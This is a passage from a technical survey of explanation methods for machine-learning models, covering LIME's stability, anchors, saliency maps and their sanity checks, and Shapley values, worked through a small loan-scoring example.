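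For the refused applicant, the narrow neighbourhood is right. Losing her steady income would lower her score by 0.3, and reducing her debt would raise it by 0.4. The wider settings mix in people without a steady income, for whom low debt adds only 0.1. If the lender limited the explanation to one feature, the default setting would give only her income, which is already steady, and leave out the debt that led to the refusal.

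The narrowest setting is not best in general. Real models have more features, and LIME has to sample. In a very narrow neighbourhood, nearly all the samples have almost no weight, so the surrogate depends on the few that remain. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the width as particularly hard to tune when there are many features.

### What happens when LIME runs again

Each run of LIME draws new random copies, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" in 2016. In later measurements, agreement between runs ranges from almost perfect to very low.

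Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data with 30 features. They ran LIME 100 times on one patient, using 1,000 altered copies of the patient's data per run, and asked for the top five features. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs. In another test of 20 runs, the same two features always took the top two places, but their order often changed, so two runs had the same top feature only 61% of the time.

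The results were much worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 24 hours of intensive-care records. The network had 600 features, one for each of 25 measurements at each hour. Pairs of runs agreed on the top feature 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another, so a doctor who ran the explanation twice would usually have seen two different main reasons.

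By contrast, Patel (2026) found in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that repeated runs mostly agreed. Patel explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, with 12 features and 5,000 copies per run. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means an identical order, and the top three features were typically the same. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a weighted regression, reached 0.997. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measured the similarity of LIME's weights between runs and got at least 0.98 on all eight datasets.

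Part of the difference is real, since Patel's model had fewer features and each run used five times as many copies, but part of it comes from the measures. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest weights. Zhou and colleagues compared sets of selected features, so a swap between two nearly equal features counts as a complete change. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes two separate indices from *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), one that compares which features the runs select and another that compares the weights those features get. For images, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs.

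Random sampling is only one source of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues also list the choice of settings, such as the width, and variation in the black box itself. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early study of the problem. The effect of changing the width has been measured far less often than the effect of rerunning the method. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* compared LIME with its own method, HF-LIME, at several widths and reported that LIME's error was larger and varied more from case to case.

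A highly stable surrogate can also fit the black box badly. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's experiments, the linear surrogates that agreed so well between runs reproduced between 24% and 89% of the variation in the black box's outputs (R² of 0.24 to 0.89). Patel's median R² was 0.545, so about half of his surrogates missed more than 45% of the variation near the case they explained. The loan model is an extreme example. When all eight applicants are weighted equally, every run gives exactly 0.45 and 0.25, but that ranking is wrong for the refused applicant.

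### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to draw more copies, but it is hard to know how many. Each time Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME selects a feature, it tests whether that feature would probably beat the runner-up again with fresh copies. If the lead is too small to be sure, S-LIME enlarges the sample. For instance, if the lead is only half as many standard errors as the test requires, it quadruples the number of copies. On the breast cancer case, with a limit of 10,000 copies, the first four features were the same in all 20 runs. On the sepsis network, with a limit of 100,000, the lowest agreement score at any of the five positions rose from 0.17 to 0.78. S-LIME needs a limit because no number of copies will separate two features that have the same effect.

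DLIME uses groups of similar cases from the training data instead of random copies. Repeated runs then give the same results, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate may be poor in regions with few training cases. The lender in the loan example could not use DLIME without the vendor's data. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances stability against fit. BayLIME adds prior beliefs about the weights, which makes the results more stable but introduces bias if the beliefs are wrong.

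These methods keep the linear surrogate, so they can help only a little when the model is not linear near the case. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the linear surrogate with a tree. An ordinary decision tree fitted better than the linear model on six of their eight datasets, and their own neural decision tree, which has softened splits, fitted better on seven. On California house prices, R² rose from 0.30 with the linear model to 0.96 with the neural tree, while stability fell only from 0.999 to 0.973. On images of handwritten digits, R² rose less, from 0.24 to 0.58, and stability fell from 0.98 to 0.82.

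It is difficult to say which remedy works best. Knab and colleagues catalogued more than 40 variants of LIME, about 20 of which address stability. Many of the papers they reviewed compared their variant only with the original LIME, so a new variant that beats the original may well be worse than one from 2021. Code was missing for about half of the work reviewed, and papers that did test against another variant often chose S-LIME or BayLIME because code for those two was available.

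Repeating the explanation takes less work than any of these methods and shows the user how much the results vary between runs. Patel did this when he tested whether grouping ages into a few bands changed LIME's weight for age. The change exceeded the difference between two ordinary runs in only two of six tests. Without the reruns, he could have mistaken noise for an effect of the grouping in the other four.

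### Anchors

A LIME explanation does not show which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with a model that rates the sentiment of sentences. In "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who assumes that "not" also counts as positive in a sentence with "not good" will expect the wrong rating.

Their alternative, an anchor, is a rule that applies to the case and makes the prediction almost certain whatever the other features are. For the sentence above, the rule is that "not" and "bad" both occur. Two numbers describe a rule A for a case x:

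- precision = the share of altered cases satisfying A that get the same prediction as x
- coverage = the share of all altered cases that satisfy A

A rule is an anchor if its precision is very probably above a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. The algorithm starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the ten most promising candidates. It spends most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. Among the anchors it finds, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

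For the refused loan applicant, with all eight kinds equally common, the candidates with one condition are:

| Rule | Precision for "refuse" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 50% | 50% |
| Long time at address | 75% | 50% |
| No low debt | 100% | 50% |

The anchor is "no low debt", which identifies the reason for her refusal without requiring a choice of neighbourhood width. But it is only a sufficient condition for refusal, so applicants with low debt may also be refused. It also doesn't show how close she came to the threshold.

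In simulations on three tabular datasets with three models each, anchors predicted the model's output for new cases with 93–100% precision. LIME explanations, applied to every new case regardless of distance, reached 66–81%. However, the anchors' coverage was only 1–29%, so an anchor often doesn't apply to the next case. Precision and coverage, like fidelity, also depend on how the analyst generates the altered cases.

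Anchors become long when the model's decision is close. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom the model assigned a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his data would have reversed the prediction, and the anchor needed nine conditions, from his age bracket to his occupation. They suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME and anchors on small medical datasets about heart disease and thyroid cancer. Anchors used an average of 3.5 features for heart disease and 4.5 for thyroid cancer, while LIME used 4.2 and 5.2, but the figures varied so much between patients that the difference means little. The paper rated LIME best for fidelity and robustness combined, although its fidelity measure cannot score anchors.

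### Shorter surrogates and fidelity

A longer surrogate can reproduce anything that a shorter one of the same type can. A two-question tree can ignore its second question, and a linear model with six features can set the sixth weight to zero. On the data used for fitting, the best long surrogate is therefore at least as faithful as the best short one, and usually more so, because a complicated model makes distinctions that a short surrogate has no room for. With the loan model and all applicants weighted equally, each added term improves the match:

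| Surrogate | Decisions matched | R² for the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for income | 75% | 0.70 |
| Weights for income and debt | 100% | 0.92 |
| Weights for income, debt, and both together | 100% | 1.00 |

The surrogate with one weight predicts 0.7 for the refused applicant, which would mean approval. The surrogate with two weights matches every decision but still gives the wrong importance to each feature in her case. Only the last surrogate is right about everything, and it is the original formula. That formula is short because the loan model is tiny. For the 23 features of the HELOC credit data, a weight for every pair of features would add 253 numbers to the first 23, and few applicants would read them.

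The type of surrogate matters as well as its length. The rule "Approve if income is steady and debt is low" is shorter than any of the useful linear models and matches every decision. But in Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's experiments, ordinary trees fitted the diabetes data much worse than linear models, with an R² of 0.56 against 0.89. An analyst can try several types and keep the one that fits best at a readable length.

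Someone still has to choose how long the simpler model can be. Craven and Shavlik let the user of Trepan set the maximum number of questions in the tree and noted that some networks may need very large trees. Ribeiro and colleagues fixed K, the maximum number of features in a LIME explanation, and left other values to future work. They also proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user. A developer who sees an R² of 0.5 could ask for more features or a different type of surrogate, but a loan applicant would need someone to explain what the number means.

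## Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly a network's output responds to each pixel or word in its input. An analyst with access to the network's internals can calculate this directly, whereas LIME greys out patches of an image and fits a linear model to the network's responses.

### Gradient maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of S, the score the network gives to a class, with respect to the input x:

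E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The value for a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay the same. Software computes the values for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. A word can't change slightly, but a language network converts each word into a list of numbers, so the analyst can take the gradient of the score with respect to those numbers and combine its components into one value per word.

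The loan model has a gradient too if its three features can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient is 0.3 + 0.3·L for steady income, 0.1 + 0.3·I for low debt, and 0 for time at address. For the refused applicant (I=1, L=0, T=1), that gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0. Her score is most sensitive to debt, which agrees with LIME's result for the narrowest neighbourhood.

Gradients fail to show which features matter where the model's output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Suppose the lender caps every score at 0.8. An applicant whose uncapped score is 0.9 gets 0.8, and a small change in any feature leaves her score the same. Her gradient is therefore zero for every feature, even though she was approved because of her income and low debt.

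Gradient maps of images tend to look grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive outlines.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by examining more than one point. The analyst chooses a baseline x̄, an input that stands for the absence of the features, which for images is usually all black. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

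IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. The contributions add up to the input's score minus the baseline's score. With an all-zero baseline and the capped model, the approved applicant's contributions are 0.39 for income and 0.21 for low debt, which add up to 0.8 − 0.2.

For the refused applicant under the original model, the line from the all-zero baseline raises income and time at address from 0 to 1 and leaves low debt at 0. The gradient for income is 0.3 along the whole line, so income contributes 0.3. The average gradient for low debt is 0.25, but low debt doesn't change, so it contributes 0.25 × 0 = 0. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) state the general rule that a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero.

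| Explanation of the refused applicant's score | Steady income | Low debt | Time at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-one baseline | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. The gradient shows what would change her current score. Integrated gradients explain the difference between her score and the baseline's, so with the all-zero baseline they explain why she scores 0.5 rather than 0.2. She presumably wants to know why she didn't score 0.9, and only the all-one baseline, which represents an ideal applicant, addresses that. If an explanation omits the baseline, she could easily conclude that debt had nothing to do with the refusal.

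Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a saliency method that compares the image with a black baseline gives little weight to the dark area that a radiologist would check for a collapsed lung.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. Let Aᵏ be the k-th grid and Z the number of positions in it. Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight, the average gradient of the class score over its positions:

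αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ)

Finally, the software stretches this small grid over the image, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

Suppose one grid has the value 2 in its top left corner and a weight of 0.5, another has the value 3 in its bottom right corner and a weight of −0.4, and all other values are zero. The weighted sum is 1.0 at the top left and −1.2 at the bottom right. Grad-CAM displays only the top left, so the viewer doesn't see the stronger evidence against the class.

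### Occlusion

Occlusion needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The analyst covers one patch of the image, records how far the score falls, and repeats this for every patch. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 784 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, so the map takes 784 extra runs of the model. For the refused applicant, setting a feature to zero is equivalent to covering a patch. Setting steady income to zero lowers her score by 0.3, while low debt is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline gives the same result.

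The analyst has to decide what to put in the covered patch. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses black pixels, but the score may then fall because the network has never seen an image with a black square. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, use a blurred copy of the same patch to stay closer to real images. Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If an X-ray contains two lesions and either is enough for the diagnosis, covering one changes the score little.

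### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector will outline a bird in a photograph without using any model. The researchers designed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the model at all.

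The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps of the same image before and after. The second test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be explaining what the properly trained network learned about the labels. The experiments used a large network for photographs and small ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

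Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Grad-CAM's pass was not entirely clear, because on one of the similarity measures (SSIM, which compares the structure of two images) its maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues got mixed results for integrated gradients. When they ignored the signs of the values, the maps stayed similar, and the bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers. When they kept the signs, the maps' rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost at once. The bird stays visible because integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and a black baseline. With random weights the gradient is noise, so the product is a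 noisy copy of the image.

### Objections to the sanity checks

The dispute over integrated gradients started with an earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied that the apparent insensitivity came from ignoring signs and counting black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline the method assigns those pixels zero for any network, which inflates the correlation between maps. When Sundararajan and Taly excluded these pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, which is what two random maps multiplied by the same image would produce.

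*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* came out later that year and reported results with and without signs. By then the two sides largely agreed about the numbers. Adebayo and colleagues maintained that an analyst looking at the picture could still mistake a random network's map for a real one, and Sundararajan and Taly had accepted that the way such maps are displayed needed more work.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. A digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, in which case the correct map would hardly change. They built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, and its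 maps marked the right object. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation as a method, but an analyst whose images contain a single centred object still can't learn much from its maps.

Binder and colleagues criticised how the randomisation test is scored. Pure random noise would score extremely well because two samples of noise are never alike, so the test favours methods that produce grainy maps. They also showed that a faithful map should not change completely. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it, so the lake should stay unmarked before and after randomisation. When they instead covered the highest-rated regions with blurred patches and measured how far the prediction fell, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients. They concluded that the randomisation test can show whether a method responds to the weights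 but can't rank the methods that do.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions of the test. The first averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of grainy maps. The second compares how complex a map is before and after all the weights are randomized. It ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so every method would pass a yes-or-no test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random values.

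Researchers still run the test, but they measure similarity more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from one of its own new methods ranked the pixels almost identically after the last three layers were randomized. The test helps catch a method that ignores the model on the task at hand. Passing it is weak evidence in a method's favor because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, a method can pass both checks and still be uninformative for the job it is needed for.

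### Whether maps mark the right place in medical images

Hospitals would like a map to show where on a scan the network found a disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others did the same task as a human benchmark. One measure was the hit rate, the share of findings where the map's brightest point, or the point a benchmark radiologist chose, fell inside the outline. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients, according to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reused the data.

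Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred more than once. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, yet the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether such misses came from the map or the network. A map that misses the device can still be faithful, because the network may have detected the device from something else in the picture.

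*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a similar gap. On 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 58% for a convolutional network and 38% for a vision transformer, against 89% for radiologists. Hit rates varied widely between types of finding. For the convolutional network, the rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data and 5% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi.

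Even the 96% may be less impressive than it looks, because the heart is in roughly the same place on every X-ray. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that a box in a trivial position is already a strong baseline on ordinary photographs, and that each of the 984 reference boxes in a standard X-ray collection was drawn by a single radiologist who had been told the finding first.

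Results on three-dimensional scans vary even more. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network. Only 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. By contrast, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a hit rate of 91% for lung tumours on 912 CT images. A hospital therefore can't assume a good result for one network and disease will hold for another.

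Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether maps can help detect mistakes, which matters more in practice than the hit rate. Between 47% and 66% of their networks' findings were false alarms. For each finding, they measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest, to see whether this separated correct findings from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the concentration of Grad-CAM maps scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The network's own confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold, scored between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the map to a detector based on confidence never improved it by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse.

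Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight-randomisation test, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. Part of the explanation is that, in many convolutional networks, the values of the Grad-CAM map before ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. In these networks, the map spreads the score over the image and adds no independent evidence about whether the score is right. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, though. A radiologist might notice an error that it misses, but only experiments with clinicians can show whether this happens.

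### Whether maps expose spurious cues

A network may learn a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the test images usually contain the same cue. Saliency maps sometimes reveal it. In *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a network wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. All four saliency methods highlighted the kind of tube doctors insert to drain this air, so the network had apparently learned to detect the treatment.

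Researchers test how reliably saliency maps reveal a cue by planting one in the training images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a white square of 5 × 5 pixels to the top left corner of every training image of a car, and the network learns to associate the square with cars. On test images with the square, the brightest point fell on it in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On images without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps.

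*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging result with a patch that marked sheep. The network misclassified a test image that lacked the patch, and the Grad-CAM map for that image showed no sign of the patch's influence. The two results may differ because the white square always occupied the same corner, so an empty corner was itself informative. In general, a person who sees only an image and its map is unlikely to discover a cue that is missing from the image, and would have to look for it in the training data.

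The planted square is also easy to recognise, and the experimenters knew where to look. Real cues can be harder to see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that shortcuts in a face collection were concentrated in recognisable areas such as the lower face, while shortcuts in chest X-rays were more diffuse. A heat map spread thinly over both lungs would give a doctor no reason to suspect a shortcut.

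Looking at many maps together helps find cues that are visible but rare. SpRAy groups the maps of many images so that an unusual strategy by the model appears as its own cluster. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) totals the maps by the type of object they mark. This detected shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the images. Both techniques suit a developer with a whole dataset better than a doctor with one patient.

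### What a marked region means to the model

A saliency map gives each pixel a number for its effect on the output. It contains no description of what the network detected there or how it combined that with the rest of the image. The loan example makes this precise. Suppose a second lender uses the score

g = 0.2 + 0.3·I + 0.4·L

Both lenders' models give the refused applicant a score of 0.5. The gradients, the integrated gradients with either baseline, and the occlusion results are also identical. But the second lender's model adds to the score for low debt whether or not the applicant has a steady income. The second lender scores someone with low debt and no steady income at 0.6 and approves the loan, while the first scores the same person at 0.3 and refuses. Nobody could tell from the refused applicant's map which lender produced it.

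Viewers tend to use their own knowledge to interpret what a saliency map highlights in an image. A radiologist who sees a chest tube marked will think that the network recognised a tube. The same map could come from a network that responds to any thin bright line, or to the changed lung tissue next to the tube. To find out which, a developer could erase the tube from the image, or draw a wire of the same brightness on a healthy lung, and run the network again.

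## Shapley values as feature weights

Occlusion removes one feature at a time, so it miscounts the effects of features that work together. The loan model gives 0.9 to an approved applicant with a steady income and low debt. She would score 0.3 without the steady income and 0.5 without the low debt. These drops of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1.0, but an applicant with neither feature scores only 0.7 less. The sum is too high because occlusion counts the interaction between income and debt twice, while Shapley values count it once and split it between the two features.

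### Averaging over orders

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed these values in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In a model, the features are the players. They join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the score when it joins. That change depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For the approved applicant, starting from an applicant with neither feature:

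| Order | Steady income adds | Low debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The averages add up to 0.7. Time at address adds nothing wherever it joins, so the table can omit it. The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that doesn't contain i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have joined. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one feature, and 1/3 when S contains two.

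Only one way of dividing the total has all of these properties:

- The values add up to the whole difference.
- Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value (symmetry).
- A feature that never adds anything gets zero (dummy).
- If two games are added together, so are each feature's values (additivity).

Additivity lets an analyst explain a model that sums many trees by explaining each tree and adding up the results. It is also the hardest property to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote game theorists who consider it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The paper gives the example of a model that multiplies independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, so if the inputs are 10 and 0.1, their product is 1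 and each gets 0.5.

### SHAP and the choice of baseline

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that LIME and five other methods explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. Among such explanations, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), and an absent feature must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution stays the same or grows, regardless of which other features are present, its number must not fall (consistency).

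This result holds only once someone has chosen v. Most trained models can't run with features missing, so an analyst has to decide what the score is when only some features are known. Lundberg and Lee use the average output given the known features. For the refused applicant (steady income, no low debt), in a population where all eight combinations are equally common, this gives:

- nothing known: 0.475
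- only her steady income known: (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7
- only her lack of low debt known: (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35
- both known: 0.5

| Order | Steady income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.7 − 0.475 = 0.225 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 |
| Debt, then income | 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.35 − 0.475 = −0.125 |
| Average | 0.1875 | −0.1625 |

The values sum to 0.025, which is her score of 0.5 minus the average of 0.475. If the baseline is an all-zero applicant instead, her steady income takes the score from 0.2 to 0.5 in either order, so income gets 0.3 and low debt 0, as with integrated gradients. Other baselines give yet other results:

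| Baseline | Baseline score | Steady income | Low debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero applicant | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All combinations equally common | 0.475 | 0.1875 | −0.1625 | 0.025 |
| 80% with a steady income, half with low debt | 0.61 | 0.075 | −0.185 | −0.11 |
| Approved applicants only | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. Income has the larger Shapley value when all combinations are equally common, but debt has the larger value when most of the lender's customers have a steady income.

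People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that people have the average prediction in mind as the alternative. For this lender, the standard calculation explains only why the refused applicant scored slightly better than the average of 0.475, a score that no applicant receives. To explain the refusal, the lender would have to use approved applicants as the baseline.

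### Exact calculation and sampling

The HELOC credit data has 23 features, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10²² ways. Even the formula that sums over sets of features instead of orders requires computing v for 8,388,608 sets.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents Tree SHAP, a faster way to compute Shapley values for decision trees. Suppose a tree computes the loan scores by splitting on income and then debt. To find v when we know only that the applicant does not have low debt, the algorithm follows both income branches and weights each by its share of the training cases. At the debt split, it follows only the branch that matches the known value. The result is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, as before. Tree SHAP tracks all feature sets at once as it moves down the tree, so its running time grows only polynomially.

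An older method by Saabas uses only the order in which the tree tests features. For the refused applicant, it gives income 0.225 and debt −0.2 if the tree tests income first, but 0.15 and −0.125 if it tests debt first, even though both trees give everyone the same score. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that this method violates consistency because it doesn't average over orders.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that SHAP values, even when computed exactly, are uninformative about the predictions of trees with unlimited depth, though informative for shallow trees.

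Other models usually require sampling. The analyst draws a random order and a random record from the data, switches the record's features to the applicant's values in that order, and notes each change in the score. Averaging over many draws approximates the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP gets there by regression, like LIME, but gives a set of s known features out of n the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

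where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With 23 features, a set with one known feature has a weight of 1/23, while a set with 11 has a weight of about one in eight million. Sets with nearly all features known also weigh heavily. LIME, by contrast, favors copies close to the case. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments, Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling orders did for similar accuracy.

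Repeated runs of Kernel SHAP agreed very well in Patel's test, but that doesn't show that their results were close to the exact Shapley values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP tool's feature rankings with the exact rankings for classifiers with yes/no features and found that they almost never matched.

### When features are correlated

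An analyst can fill in an unknown feature with values from anyone in the data, which treats it as independent of the known features, or can condition on the known features by using only people who share them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two choices agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning but assumed independence to make the calculation easier, so when features are dependent, Kernel SHAP doesn't compute SHAP values as they defined them.

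Suppose everyone with a steady income has lived at the same address for a long time, and nobody else has. Half of all applicants have a steady income and, independently, half have low debt. The loan model still ignores time at address. Now imagine another model that gives the same scores to all of these people but gives 0 to anyone with only one of steady income and long residence. Nobody like that exists, so the two models agree on every real applicant. For the refused applicant:

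| Model and treatment of unknown features | Steady income | Low debt | Time at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model, independent | 0.1875 | −0.1625 | 0 |
| Loan model, conditioning | 0.1 | −0.175 | 0.1 |
| Other model, independent | 0.083 | −0.142 | 0.083 |

Because time at address reveals whether someone has a steady income, conditioning gives it as much credit as income. If the analyst leaves time at address out of the explanation, income gets 0.1875, compared with 0.1 before and the 0.2 that the two features shared. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers, depending on whether they include a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

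Treating features as independent causes the opposite problem. The analyst has to score impossible people, such as someone with a steady income who has just moved, and the other model's attributions depend on those scores. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations looked fair.

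Kumar and colleagues see no good way out of this choice. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include SHAP's creators, Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. Predicted risk fell far more when the Shapley values behind the ranking treated features as independent. This supports their advice for loan applicants, but the test favored that treatment because, in a linear model, a feature's Shapley value under independence is exactly the change from replacing the feature with its average.

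Chen and colleagues prefer conditioning for discovering relationships in the data. They used real gene measurements from leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 because it shares credit among correlated genes, even if the model picked only one of them. In a separate test on health records, conditioning gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help an auditor detect a model that relies on substitutes for a sensitive feature its developers left out.

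*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same advice and suggests using causal knowledge as an alternative. One such method adds features only in orders that put causes before their effects. If a steady income lets people stay at an address, income then gets 0.2 and time at address gets 0. But the method requires knowing the causes, and Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the results are so sensitive to that knowledge. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tries a compromise by restricting the artificial cases to realistic ones.

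### Acting on a Shapley value

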